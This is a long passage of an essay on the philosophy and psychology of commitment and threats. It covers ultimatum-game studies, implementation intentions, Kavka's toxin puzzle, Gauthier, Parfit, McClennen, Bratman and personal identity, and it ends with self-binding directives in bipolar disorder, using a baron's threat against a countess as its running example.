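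Van Leeuwen and colleagues concluded that we should expect imperfect recognition where both types survive. If recognition were impossible, people who reject would earn less and die out, and if it were perfect, people who accept would earn less and become rarer.

In an experiment reported the same year in Reed, DeScioli and Pinker's *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, proposers saw a film clip of an angry or a neutral face with a written demand. When the demand was for 70% of the money, they offered more if the face was angry. But as van Leeuwen and colleagues point out, the people in the clips were actors who never had to accept or reject an offer. The experiment supports the idea that looking angry brings better offers, which is also true for a mimic, but it cannot show that people who look angry will retaliate.

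### Can observers pick out the people who will retaliate?

Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested this by photographing and filming responders before telling them about the game. The responders, students in Tilburg, faced the camera with a neutral expression for the photographs. They then played for real money with proposers who could not see them. Of the 131 proposers, 69 made the low offer, and 20 of those 69 offers were rejected. Nobody rejected the high offer.

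Observers in Amsterdam then looked at pairs of responders, one who had rejected the low offer and one who had accepted it, and tried to identify the rejecter. They could earn €5 for a correct answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the observers saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 54.8% |
| Silent videos | 51.7% |
| Photographs, when the person who rejected was among the angriest quarter of responders | 61.8% |

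Observers did better than chance with photographs (p < 0.001), but their results with videos were not statistically distinguishable from chance (p = 0.16). The abstract of the later journal version, also called *Predictably Angry*, covers only the photographs and reports that observers did 10% better than random guessing. That is the same small advantage in relative terms, since 54.8 is about 10% more than 50.

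The figure for the angriest responders looks better, but it rests on only seven people who rejected and on estimates of anger. Software measured the anger on responders' faces just after they saw the low offer, but it got readings for only 25 of the 69. The researchers estimated the rest from facial asymmetry, the only trait they found to predict anger in those 25. In the direct readings, the people who rejected were angrier on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

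Facial asymmetry also predicted rejection itself. An observer who always picked the less symmetrical face would have been right 69% of the time. Observers used this cue, but less than they should have.

An advantage of this size would usually not protect a responder when there are only two possible offers, because it would not change which one the proposer makes. A proposer who wants to earn as much as possible on average should offer €5 rather than €2 only if he thinks the chance that €2 will be rejected is above three in seven, or 43%. About 29% of the responders who got the low offer rejected it. Suppose a proposer judges from one face that the responder would reject €2, and believes such judgements are right 54.8% of the time, both for responders who would reject and for those who would accept. He should then raise his estimate from 29% to 33%, and still offer €2.

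It might matter more where proposers can adjust their offers by small amounts. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite evolutionary models in which even slight knowledge of other people's preferences changes which preferences survive. In one, by Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), fair offers spread if proposers know something about what a responder will accept. But those proposers learn this from the offers the responder has accepted before, which are better evidence than a stranger's face.

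The sums were also small. A responder who rejected the low offer gave up €2 to cost the proposer €7. Someone who would gladly do that may still stay silent if, like the baron, he would ruin himself by acting. The experiment provides no evidence on how many people would retaliate if it would ruin them, or on whether observers could recognize those people.

### If-then plans

Anger is hard to acquire on purpose. Psychologists have studied a simpler form of self-alteration that anyone can attempt, called an implementation intention. A person with a goal makes a plan of the form "if situation Y arises, I will do X". The "if" part specifies when and where to act, and the "then" part specifies how. According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), making the plan creates a strong mental link between the situation and the response. The person delegates control to the situation, so that encountering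 it prompts the action.

This changes how the action starts, but not the outside situation or the goal. It comes close to binding in the strict sense, because the person has less need to decide again. But the link only makes the response more likely, and he can still reconsider.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) combined 94 independent tests with more than 8,000 participants in total. It found that people who formed implementation intentions did better, on average, by 0.65 standard deviations (d = 0.65) than people who didn't. If results in both groups follow a bell curve, the average person with such a plan did better than about 74% of people without one.

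The most recent meta-analysis, *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), is much larger. It covered 642 tests and found effects on thoughts, feelings and behaviour ranging from d = 0.27 to d = 0.66. By the same calculation, the lower figure puts the average planner ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal. Some plans specified ignoring something as the response, so a resolution to ignore threats would at least have a form that has been tested.

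These results have limited implications for threats because motivation matters. The plans help people do things that serve a goal they have. After the countess refuses, exposing her serves none of the baron's goals and costs him 100. Even if he rehearsed "if she refuses, I will tell everyone" for weeks, we could not predict whether he would go through with it from an average over tests of people pursuing their own goals.

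She would also have to know about his plan. In a second game, van Leeuwen and colleagues asked responders to state in advance whether they would accept each possible offer. Their answers were binding, so each responder chose a strategy in a calm moment. Observers who tried to tell from photographs and videos which of two responders had chosen to reject a €2 offer were right 50.5% of the time, no better than chance.

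## 1983 to 1998: whether a plan alone can bind

An if-then plan makes an action more likely, much as a habit does, but that doesn't mean having made the plan gives a person any reason to carry it out. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, isolates the question of whether it does by describing an agent who has only his own decision to rely on.

An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you trust will detect whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will arrive hours before you would drink it, and you may change your mind once you have been paid.

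You cannot plan to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow, because someone who plans to drop it does not intend to drink. The contract also forbids the usual ways of binding yourself. You may not hire a hitman to kill you, or agree to give all your assets to a political party you dislike, if you fail to drink. You also may not pay a hypnotist to implant the intention, or arrange to forget the relevant facts.

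### Why a clear-headed agent cannot win the money

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, reconstructs the argument in steps, which come to this:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking cannot change which.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink.
3. You will have a substantial reason not to drink, namely the pain.
4. You can see all this tonight.
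5. You cannot intend to do something if you believe that you will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
6. So you cannot form the intention tonight, and you cannot win the money.

Step 5 depends on what an intention is. If intentions were commands you give yourself, you could simply issue the command at midnight. Kavka held that they are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, such as the consequences the agent hopes for. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. He compared intention with belief, which you can't adopt just because someone offers to pay you. He left some doubt about how strict this limit is, writing that you cannot form the intention or would have extreme difficulty doing so.

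His earlier example, nuclear deterrence, involved a conditional intention and moral reasons against carrying it out. The toxin puzzle has neither, so the difficulty does not come from morality or from the hope that the occasion will never arise. The baron has the same difficulty with his threat.

If Kavka is right, the plan you make at midnight gives you no reason to drink the toxin in the afternoon. You might grit your teeth and mutter "I will drink that toxin" until you somehow resolved to do it, and your resolve might still be strong enough the next day to make you drink. It would then cause you to drink without giving you a reason to.

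### Gauthier's first answer

David Gauthier rejected step 2. In a 1984 article on deterrence and in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he applied the test of rationality to dispositions instead of acts. The book, as quoted in Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), defines a disposition to choose as rational if and only if a person who has it can expect his choices to bring him at least as much utility as he would get with any other disposition. An act is then rational if it comes from a rational disposition, even when the act itself leaves him worse off.

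Suppose the baron thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance the countess would refuse if she knew he was certain to carry out his threat. Being certain to reveal was worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 to him on average, while being known to back down was worth 0, so he had good reason to become a man who would reveal. By Gauthier's rule, it is therefore rational for him to reveal after she has refused, although he loses 100 and gains nothing by doing so. He could rationally back down only if the situation differed from the one he had foreseen, or if he realized that he had reasoned badly at the start, and her refusal meets neither condition because he had allowed for it.

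On this account, the plan is one of the later baron's own reasons for acting. Gauthier argued that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. He also held that a threatener should carry out a threat that has failed to deter, because the threat's expected value had depended on her willingness to carry it out.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answered the last point by asking, "But why should she remain faithful now?" He agreed with Gauthier that people should acquire dispositions that benefit them, and disagreed only about whether the resulting acts are rational. The baron may be rational to make himself vengeful but irrational when he takes revenge, just as Parfit's robbery victim is rational to take the drug but irrational under its influence.

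Parfit argued that a policy of this kind requires only the intention or the disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. If the countess pays, she does so because she detects the baron's disposition to expose her. Actually exposing her would not help him get the payment. We can want the baron to have that disposition without having to approve of the exposure.

Perhaps the baron cannot acquire the disposition while he believes that revealing would be irrational. He would then have a practical reason to change his belief, but a useful belief can be false. Gauthier had imagined a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality. Parfit added that if the demon rewarded the belief that only people called Bertie in pink bow ties act rationally, the reward would not make it true. He also reported an objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Gauthier's original argument started from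 the standard theory that a rational act is one that best serves the agent's interests. Kagan objected that if this theory is true, Gauthier's incompatible theory is false, and if it is false, its advice to believe Gauthier's theory gives us no reason to believe it.

For Parfit, then, the earlier plan may cause the baron to reveal, but it gives him no reason to. That seems right once he has heard her refuse. But it creates a difficulty for an agent who wants the toxin money, because Parfit admitted that someone who thinks an act irrational may need drugs or hypnosis to become disposed to do it, and Kavka's contract forbids such methods.

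Greene proposes treating decision theory as a science of thought experiments, in which we have to decide what to vary. If we hold the countess's refusal fixed and vary the baron's act, silence beats revealing by 100. If we instead vary his way of deciding and let her respond to it, the man who would reveal averages 4.5 and the man who wouldn't gets 0. Greene favours theories that do well in the second kind of experiment, and he groups Gauthier's with several others, including cohesive decision theory. Parfit never disputed that the man who would reveal does better on average.

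### A test that favours promises over threats

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, withdrew his defence of carrying out failed threats. He began with promises, which he called assurances, and a story adapted from Hume. Two neighbours would both do better if they harvested together. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and the other's a fortnight from now. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Once he has received help, he will only lose by returning it. The neighbour can see this, so each harvests alone.

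A sincere assurance would solve the problem, but the farmer can give one only if he believes he will have sufficient reason to honour it. Gauthier concluded that once the farmer has made a commitment, he should look beyond what each act will bring from then on and compare how his life will go if he keeps the commitment with how he would have expected it to go if he had made none. If keeping it is at least as good, he should consider only acts compatible with it. Otherwise, the commitment was foolish and he should do whatever is now best.

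Gauthier compares keeping a commitment with never having made it, not with the best bargain the person could have struck. He gives the example of a man who offers $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50. If the object is worth $100 to the man, he would have done no better by making no offer, so he should pay, even if he could get away without paying. But someone who promises to meet a friend "come what may", and then remembers that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, should break the promise, because he would have done better not to make it.

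The table applies the test to the toxin, the baron and a version of the harvest in which chance determines what the deal is worth to the first farmer.

| | Best act now available | Keeping the commitment | Never having made one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin, with the money in the bank | $1 million, no illness | $1 million, a day's illness | No money, no illness |
| Harvest, after good luck | 10 | 8 | 5 |
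| Harvest, after bad luck | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Baron, after a refusal | 0 | −100 | 0 |

In every row, the agent would now do better by abandoning the commitment. In his test, Gauthier first sets this aside and compares the second column with the third. By that comparison, you should drink the toxin, because a day's illness with $1 million is better than no illness and no money.

Gauthier supported this answer by imagining that you could convince the billionaire by spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth that would release the toxin in the morning. Most people would think that worth a million dollars. Gauthier thought it must then be rational just to make up your mind to drink, which would spare you the uncomfortable night. But unlike a person tied to the couch, a person who has only made up his mind still has to choose to pick up the vial in the morning. The example shows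 that the result is worth having, but not that a decision alone can produce it.

The baron fails the test if she refuses, since exposure leaves him at −100 and he would have had 0 without the threat. The same is true of almost any failed threat of this kind. Carrying out the threat is by definition worse for the threatener than giving way, so he ends up worse off than if he had given way from the start.

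The farmer has to honour his assurance only after his neighbour has helped him, when he knows that giving it was a success, whereas the baron has to carry out his threat only after learning that it has failed. Gauthier had previously thought that a foreseen failure changed nothing, but he now argued that it matters, because the threatener believed that threatening was his best course and has discovered that it wasn't. A rational baron who accepts this knows in advance that he would back down, so he cannot sincerely make the threat.

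On this revised view, the earlier plan is still a reason, but only while the agent is better off for having made it. That restriction can itself leave the agent worse off. In the risky harvest there is an 80% chance of good luck, so the first farmer can expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 if he gives an assurance and always honours it, compared with 5 if he works alone. But on the revised view he should break his word after bad luck, so the most he can sincerely promise is to return the help if his luck is good. The neighbour would get 10 if he returned it and 0 otherwise, an average of 8. She would get 9 by working alone, so she turns him down.

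Gauthier's remedy was to apply the test to policies as well as single commitments. A firm may lose money by retaliating against a particular price cut and still be better off than if it had never had a policy of retaliating. Some threats can therefore be rational again. Suppose the baron has collected 10 from each of eleven earlier victims because they knew his policy, and a twelfth refuses. If he exposes her, he loses 100 and his total is 110 − 100 = 10. That is more than the 0 he would have had without the policy, so under the test he should expose her despite the loss.

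Parfit objected to a similar rule, under which it is rational to act on a disposition if acquiring it has made one's life go better. He returned to his islander who ignores threats, and supposed that this disposition had once saved the man's life. The bomber now threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so the islander will soon be free if he gives in. Under the rule, he should still refuse and be blown up, because his earlier gain outweighs the loss.

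A narrower rule would avoid this by letting him act on the disposition only if having it now makes his life go better. But Parfit pointed out that the farmer could then break his promise. Being trustworthy benefits the farmer while he is seeking help, but once it is his turn to help, he would do better to lose that disposition, at least long enough to break his word. It is hard to find a rule of this kind that requires the farmer to act on a disposition because it benefited him in the past but doesn't require the same of the islander.

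Levy objects to Gauthier's test, which judges a whole course of action by comparing its outcome with that of another course. He grants that intending to drink and then drinking is better than doing neither, but denies that this makes the drinking rational. He argues that the drinking should be judged the same way, against not drinking, which has the better outcome. Gauthier could reply that people do better overall if they carry out good plans, but Levy answers that a good plan may still contain an irrational act. He accepts that a past intention might count as some reason to drink, but holds that the pain outweighs it.

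### Resolute and sophisticated choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen approached the problem through sequences of choices in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His myopic chooser corresponds to Strotz's spendthrift, and his sophisticated chooser, who rejects any plan he foresees abandoning, to Strotz's consistent planner. In these terms, Levy notes, Kavka's argument is that you can't intend to drink because you can't help being sophisticated about what you will prefer tomorrow.

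McClennen added the resolute chooser, who adopts a plan and then follows it, even though he would choose differently if he came to the later decision without a plan. In the earlier example of a choice between 6 units of satisfaction at time 0, 10 at time 1 and 15 at time 2, the sophisticated chooser takes the 6, while the resolute chooser turns down the 6 and then the 10, and gets the 15 without having to pay anyone to bind him.

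At time 1 the consumer would still prefer the 10, since the 15 is then worth only 7.5 to him. McClennen defends holding out on the grounds that resoluteness benefits the later self as well as the earlier one. A sophisticated consumer would have used up his opportunity at time 0 and would have nothing to look forward to at time 1, while the resolute consumer has a prospect worth 7.5. Levy's objection to Gauthier applies here too, because the 10 is still available and the later self would gain more by taking it.

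A sophisticated chooser's plan gives his later self no reason to act. To get a particular result, he has to use causal means, such as a penalty or a rope. A resolute chooser treats the plan as a reason, and McClennen thought rationality should include the ability to do this. Greene quotes McClennen's description of the book as "a brief for rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability". But the argument from mutual benefit does not help the refused baron. If he is resolute, his later self gets −100, whereas a sophisticated baron would never have made the threat and would have 0.

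A sophisticated chooser treats his future conduct as something to predict. In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes predicting what one will do, which depends on evidence, from deciding what to do, which depends on reasons for doing it. She argues that the two can work together, as when a whistle-blower decides to testify partly because she is certain that her resolve will hold. Like a sophisticated chooser, the whistle-blower predicts her own conduct, and she predicts that she will be resolute.

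Sometimes a person predicts that he will do something he now thinks he should not do. Hieronymi discusses Professor Procrastinate, a standard character in this literature, who should write a review but knows he won't finish it. She thinks he would do better to decline the invitation than to trust a resolution he expects to break. But by planning around his future decision, he treats it as if someone else were going to make it. She regards this as a lack of unity and a familiar defect of agency, even when the strategy is good. Ulysses shows the same defect when he has himself tied to the mast.

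The diagnosis fits Strotz's consumer if he believes he ought to wait. It is less convincing for the baron, who predicts that he will stay silent after a refusal and thinks silence will then be the right choice. He trusts his later judgement, but he wants the countess to expect him to act differently.

### Bratman on when to stick to an intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave plans a more ordinary purpose. As Verbeek explains his theory, people have limited time and reasoning ability, so they settle some questions in advance. Someone who has decided to attend a conference can move on to how to get there, and no longer considers going to a faculty meeting on the same day. He could still go to the meeting, but reopening the question without new information would be irrational. Since plans work by limiting reconsideration, we might expect Bratman to say that you should drink the toxin.

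Michael Bratman proposed in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998) that whether to stick to an intention one would now prefer to abandon depends partly on how one will look back on the choice. In the cases that favour sticking to it, the person will be glad afterwards if he follows through and will regret it if he doesn't. Writers usually call this the no-regret condition.

Verbeek's Ulysses has decided to go home but expects to want a drink when he passes the bar. He meets the condition if a night of drinking will leave him with regrets the next morning. The toxin drinker fails it, because he will have nothing to regret if he pockets the million and pours the toxin away, and he will wish he hadn't drunk the toxin if he does. He can foresee this, so he still cannot form the intention to drink it. The baron also fails the condition, since he will be glad he kept silent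 after a refusal and would regret exposing them both.

Bratman and Gauthier therefore agree about the baron's single threat but disagree about the toxin. Their tests also give different results for the farmer. If he cares only about how his own life goes, he won't regret breaking his word once he has reached Florida. By Gauthier's test, he should return the help anyway, because he is better off than if he had never promised. Bratman's condition gives him no reason to, although he may have a moral one.

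For Bratman, the earlier plan is a reason in that it settles what the person should do unless he has grounds to reconsider. Verbeek doubts that expected regret can explain the plan's authority. Ulysses can foresee the regret just as well at the door of the bar as he could earlier, so the regret is not a reason specific to his earlier decision. Verbeek suggests instead that Ulysses distrusts his future judgement. Ulysses thinks he may misjudge how much the evening is worth when his friends call to him, so he has a reason to decide beforehand.

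Not every expected change of preference justifies this distrust. Verbeek imagines an eleven-year-old boy who finds girls disgusting but has noticed that older boys do not. The boy has no reason to think his preference at sixteen will be a mistake, so he should not commit himself now to avoiding girls. The baron has even less reason to bind himself, because he expects his later self to see the situation correctly.

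### Resoluteness without devices

In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022), Andreou surveys these arguments and defends resoluteness, which she defines as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences. For example, a woman who wants a comfortable retirement has to save small amounts for many years. Each month she would rather leave the saving to her future selves, since one contribution makes almost no difference, but she also prefers saving every month to never saving. She could pay for an arrangement that locks her money away. Andreou suggests that this may be "needlessly roundabout", because a rational agent can resolve to save and then do so. Such arrangements might be needed only to make up for an irrational lack of resolve.

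That reverses Elster's view that a rational person needs devices because a decision cannot bind him. Andreou thinks people can be sincere about their goals and still fail to use a device, because a suitable one may be hard to find, and someone who puts off saving may also put off looking for it.

If such a saver is resolute, she treats her earlier plan as a reason to make this month's payment. But Andreou also allows that people sometimes follow through out of habit, without deliberating, and in those cases the plan need only cause the payment.

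She also suggests that the apparent conflict between a good way of deciding and the bad acts it produces disappears if we judge both as wholes or both as they unfold through time. Before the baron makes his demand, his best plan as a whole may include both the disposition to reveal and the act of revealing after a refusal. Once the countess has refused, revealing would leave him 100 worse off, and so would keeping a disposition that makes him sure to reveal, so he should get rid of it if he can. Parfit reached the same conclusion about dispositions that turn out to be disastrous. Judging the disposition and the act in the same way keeps the baron from contradicting himself, but he still has to choose which way to judge them. After a refusal, he should expose the countess if he judges the plan as a whole, but stay silent if he judges it as it unfolds.

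## Since 1984: whether the altered agent is the same agent

Gauthier and McClennen could ask the refused baron to honour his plan because they took it to be his own. It is less obvious that the plan is still his own if he has altered himself since making it. Whether the vengeful baron is the same agent as the calm one depends on which of at least four meanings of "same agent" is used.

The baron may be the same continuing person, with one body and one history. He may have the same values, wanting the same things as strongly as before. He may decide in the same way, such as by always taking the option with the highest payoff. Or he may have the same policy, so that he would act as before in every situation he could meet. The table compares the calm baron with whoever would expose the countess.

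| How the threat became certain | Same person | Same values | Same way of deciding | Same policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He signed a bond that costs him 101 if he stays silent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He nursed his pride until revenge was worth 101 to him | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| He trained himself to do whatever he has announced | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| He gave the evidence to a vengeful brother | No | No | Yes | No |

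The bond leaves his policy alone because he would always have revealed if silence had cost him more. The other answers about policy depend on where the policy starts. If the calm baron intended from the beginning to make himself vengeful, he already had a plan that ended in revealing. (For a program, the corresponding dispute is whether rewritten code makes a different agent.)

### Psychological continuity and the young Russian

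In a later part of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asked what makes someone the same person over time. He argued that being the same person consists only in certain physical and psychological relations between the person at one time and at another, a view he called reductionism. Suikkanen explains in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* that it follows from reductionism that the question whether someone is still the same person sometimes has no meaningful answer.

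Parfit distinguished two psychological relations. Connectedness consists of direct links, as when someone remembers an experience, carries out an earlier intention or still has an old desire. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so it can last even as connectedness fades. A man of sixty may remember little of being ten and share few of the boy's aims, but he is psychologically continuous with the boy if each year of his life was strongly connected to the next.

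Parfit thought that psychological connectedness and continuity both give a person reason to care about his future, and that it is not irrational to care less where connectedness is weaker. He accepted that an old man is just as much himself as he was in his youth, but compared this to the fact that modern Austria is still just as much Austria, which he said a descendant of the Habsburg emperors could rightly call trivial.

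By these standards, a baron who has acquired only a thirst for revenge has changed very little. He keeps the same memories, friends and habits, and the episode may last only a week. Parfit's example of a great break was a pleasure-seeking Italian youth who became St Francis.

A person may nevertheless care about one link more than all the others. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to refuse consent if he changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking her is only "his corrupted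 later self".

In middle age he does ask, and he says that he releases her from her promise. Ordinarily that would settle the matter, since anyone of sound mind can waive a promise made to him, whatever he said when he received it. If a general orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A smoker who begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold is different because addiction clouds his judgement, as the Sirens' song clouded Ulysses'. Parfit stipulated that the wife doesn't think her husband's judgement is clouded.

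She can still think herself bound if she believes that she made the promise to the young man she married, not to the older man. If she had promised a man that she would help his children and he then died, nobody could release her from that promise, and she may regard the young man as gone in a similar way. The document is an ordinary commitment device, but it holds only if she refuses to treat the older man as entitled to revoke it.

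Parfit anticipated the objection that people could use this way of talking to escape their obligations, as when a man says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning. He replied that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins, but people can tell sincere claims from insincere ones. He also said that the Russian case is partly about what the wife believes and whom she loves. A wife who preferred her husband as an older man might see the same change as growing up, and the facts of his psychology would not prove her wrong. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), a reply devoted to this example, argues that the case is more complex than Parfit supposed and that his world might be much harder to live in.

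A man can clearly promise to help "you, and all of your later selves", because he can promise to help other people. It is less clear that he can promise on behalf of his own later selves, since it is plausible that a person can commit only himself. If the vengeful baron were a later self in this sense, the calm baron's announcement might not bind him. The threat would be no weaker, because it depends on what the vengeful baron will do and not on what he is obliged to do.

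### One life, or a series of moments

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Christine Korsgaard (1989) accepted for the sake of argument that Parfit was right about the metaphysics, but argued that an agent must still treat himself as one agent over time. She starts with unity at a single moment. Surgeons have sometimes cut the nerves that join the two halves of a patient's brain. One man who had this operation reached for his wife with one hand and tried to fend her off with the other. The two halves have to settle such disagreements because they share one body. A person who deliberates also thinks of himself as choosing among his desires instead of waiting to see which is strongest, so he has to identify with some way of choosing.

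Korsgaard extends this argument to a whole life. Careers, friendships and even healthy habits take time, and people can't pursue them without counting on their later selves to continue. She thinks we are one person because we lead one life, not the reverse, as we usually think. Parfit had compared a person to a nation, whose members share only a history and a territory. Korsgaard instead compares a person to a state, which citizens create by adopting a way of making decisions together.

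Writers on personal identity often imagine mad surgeons who change someone's memories or character. Korsgaard thinks we feel the victim is lost partly because the change came from outside. On her view, a person who initiates the change herself may become very different and still be the same person, even if the means are artificial. For example, a coward who sincerely wants courage might get it from surgery or medication instead of practice.

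So the baron may remain the same agent if he takes a drug to make himself vengeful, but not if an enemy slips it to him. Parfit's robbery victim also passes, since he chose to drink the drug. The coward is an easier case than the baron because she will presumably be glad of her courage and use it in deciding what to do, whereas the baron wants a desire that will defeat his better judgement when the time comes. If he later regards his rage as something that merely happens to him, it is unclear whether he is still the author of his actions, even though he was the author of the change. Korsgaard leaves open some related cases, such as people transformed by tragedy.

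In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden denies that rationality requires any unity over time. He describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who keeps switching between interpretations of quantum mechanics during the day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, yet physicists at a conference may hold these same interpretations between them and each be rational. Hedden explains that the physicists have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. If the physicists had the same evidence, they would have to agree too, so the contrast can be explained without a special requirement that a person agree with himself over time.

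Hedden supports this with a case in which a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and builds an exact duplicate in both Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman. But if the one in Los Angeles learns something new, we can work out what she should believe from her evidence without settling who she is. Hedden concludes that what a person should believe now does not depend directly on what she believed before. He thinks replacing identity with psychological continuity doesn't help, because it is no clearer why continuity with someone should bear on what the evidence supports.

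That argument concerns belief, but in *Reasons without Persons* (2015), Hedden applies the same idea to rationality in general. He holds that your earlier and later selves are related in the same way as two distinct agents. On this view, the calm baron's plan has no more authority over the refused baron than a plan his brother made for him. Stable intentions are useful, like a good memory, but a person who lacks them isn't irrational.

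The past can still matter through its effects on the present. If the baron has really come to want revenge more than he fears ruin, he has that desire when she refuses, and so has a reason to act on it. On Hedden's view, then, the baron can give his later self a reason by changing what he wants, but not merely by making a plan. McClennen's resolute chooser needs the plan itself to be a reason.

*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) objects that at least one requirement of rationality does apply over time, namely the requirement to fill in the details of plans one has only partly made. This modest exception would require the baron to settle how much to demand once he has decided to make a demand, but it wouldn't require him to carry out a threat that he now has every reason to abandon.

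### Which self may bind the other

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The same man has given them two orders, first to keep him tied up and later to let him go.

Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the Art of Self-Management*, had described ordinary people in similar terms. He wrote that a smoker or a dieter behaves like two people, one who wants clean lungs or a lean body and another who wants tobacco or dessert. The "straight" self is in charge most of the time, but the wayward one needs only occasional control to spoil the plan. Some smokers therefore carry no cigarettes, and some dieters have had their jaws wired shut. The two selves cannot negotiate as two people could, because they are never present at the same time.

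The names "straight" and "wayward" already favour one side. Elster's account of Ulysses also does so, by treating the earlier self as rational and the later one as weak. That seems right for a man who hears the Sirens, but the general's two orders show that we cannot favour the earlier self just because it came first. If we take the talk of two selves literally, Elster's later doubts about constitutions also apply, because the earlier self is binding someone else.

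Schelling took up the legal side in two lectures at the University of Michigan, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982). He observed that the law usually does not help people bind themselves, though it could. A man cannot have his overeating self locked up on a "fat farm" against that self's will. Nor can he make a binding agreement to be put to death if his mind or body deteriorates, at least if he then pleads for his life. Part of the difficulty is that it is sometimes unclear which self the law should treat as authentic.

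### Medical instructions to overrule a later self

Advance directives, in which people state what treatment they would accept or refuse if they became unable to decide, raise this difficulty in practice. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that a competent person's directive should govern her care even after she has developed dementia and seems content with her new life. He thought respecting her autonomy means respecting the choices she made about her life as a whole while she was competent. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should give weight to the interests the patient has now, when she may no longer care about what mattered to her before. If dementia has left few psychological connections, someone who follows Parfit might also doubt that the directive's author had any authority over this patient.

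Dworkin's position has a limit that matters for precommitment, since he held, as Kopeikin notes, that a person's present autonomy overrides her earlier autonomy as long as she is competent. Kopeikin also cites the philosopher Jennifer Radden, who regards both changing one's mind and binding oneself as central expressions of autonomy.

In a psychiatric self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, a person instructs clinicians to treat them during a future severe episode of illness even if they refuse at the time. People with bipolar disorder have particular reason to consider one, because their episodes tend to recur and they usually regain the ability to make decisions between episodes. The main worry is that clinicians might enforce a directive too early, while the person can still decide. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports advance planning but calls for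 an end to all involuntary treatment.

In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a survey of people with the condition. The charity Bipolar UK sent it to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in late 2017, and 932 people who reported a clinical diagnosis completed it. Respondents were asked whether an advance care plan should hold even if the person no longer agrees with it during an episode. Of those who completed the survey, 719 (77%) thought this was definitely or probably a good idea, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) were against it.

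The researchers then studied the reasons that 565 of the participants had written down. Nearly two thirds of these people had been in hospital for their mental health, and about a third had been formally detained.

| View of self-binding directives | People | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 (82%) | Illness distorts their thinking (411 people) |
| Ambivalent | 37 (7%) | Practical problems in writing or using a directive (36 people) |
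| Against | 65 (12%) | Practical problems (33 people) |

Some supporters described the change as one of identity. One wrote, "I'm a different person with different thoughts, feelings and reactions" when depressed or manic. Another, who had given staff permission to detain them, said this "gives back the power to me". Among opponents, 26 said their thinking when ill could still be valid, and 26 feared harm to their rights or self-respect. Several people worried they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document.

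The 82% figure somewhat overstates support, because only 31% of neutral respondents gave usable reasons, compared with 64% of supporters and 72% of opponents. The 77% comes from the whole sample, but only about one in eighteen people on the mailing list completed the survey or a parallel one for carers. The question also began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, found more interest in self-binding among people who had experienced compulsory treatment and among people who trusted mental health services. Those without that trust may be less willing to give clinicians such power.

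Most respondents assumed that clinicians would use a directive only once illness had impaired the person's ability to decide, so their support doesn't extend to binding a clear-headed person who has changed his mind. Even those who wrote of becoming a different person mostly justified the directive by saying that this person thinks badly, which is compatible with their being one person throughout.

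A patient asks others to obey her well self and overrule the altered one, but the baron, while calm, wants his altered self to prevail. The countess will pay only if she expects it to.

### Where identity matters to a threat

The countess needs only to know what will happen if she refuses. Exposure would harm her just as much whether it came from the old baron, a new one, his brother or a machine. Questions about identity can mislead her only if she uses the old baron's conduct to predict the new one's. If he had backed down many times before he changed, that record would be poor evidence about him now. An opponent who had only a program's old code would have the same problem. To predict what he will do from what he did before, she needs his values and way of deciding to have stayed the same, or to know how they have changed.

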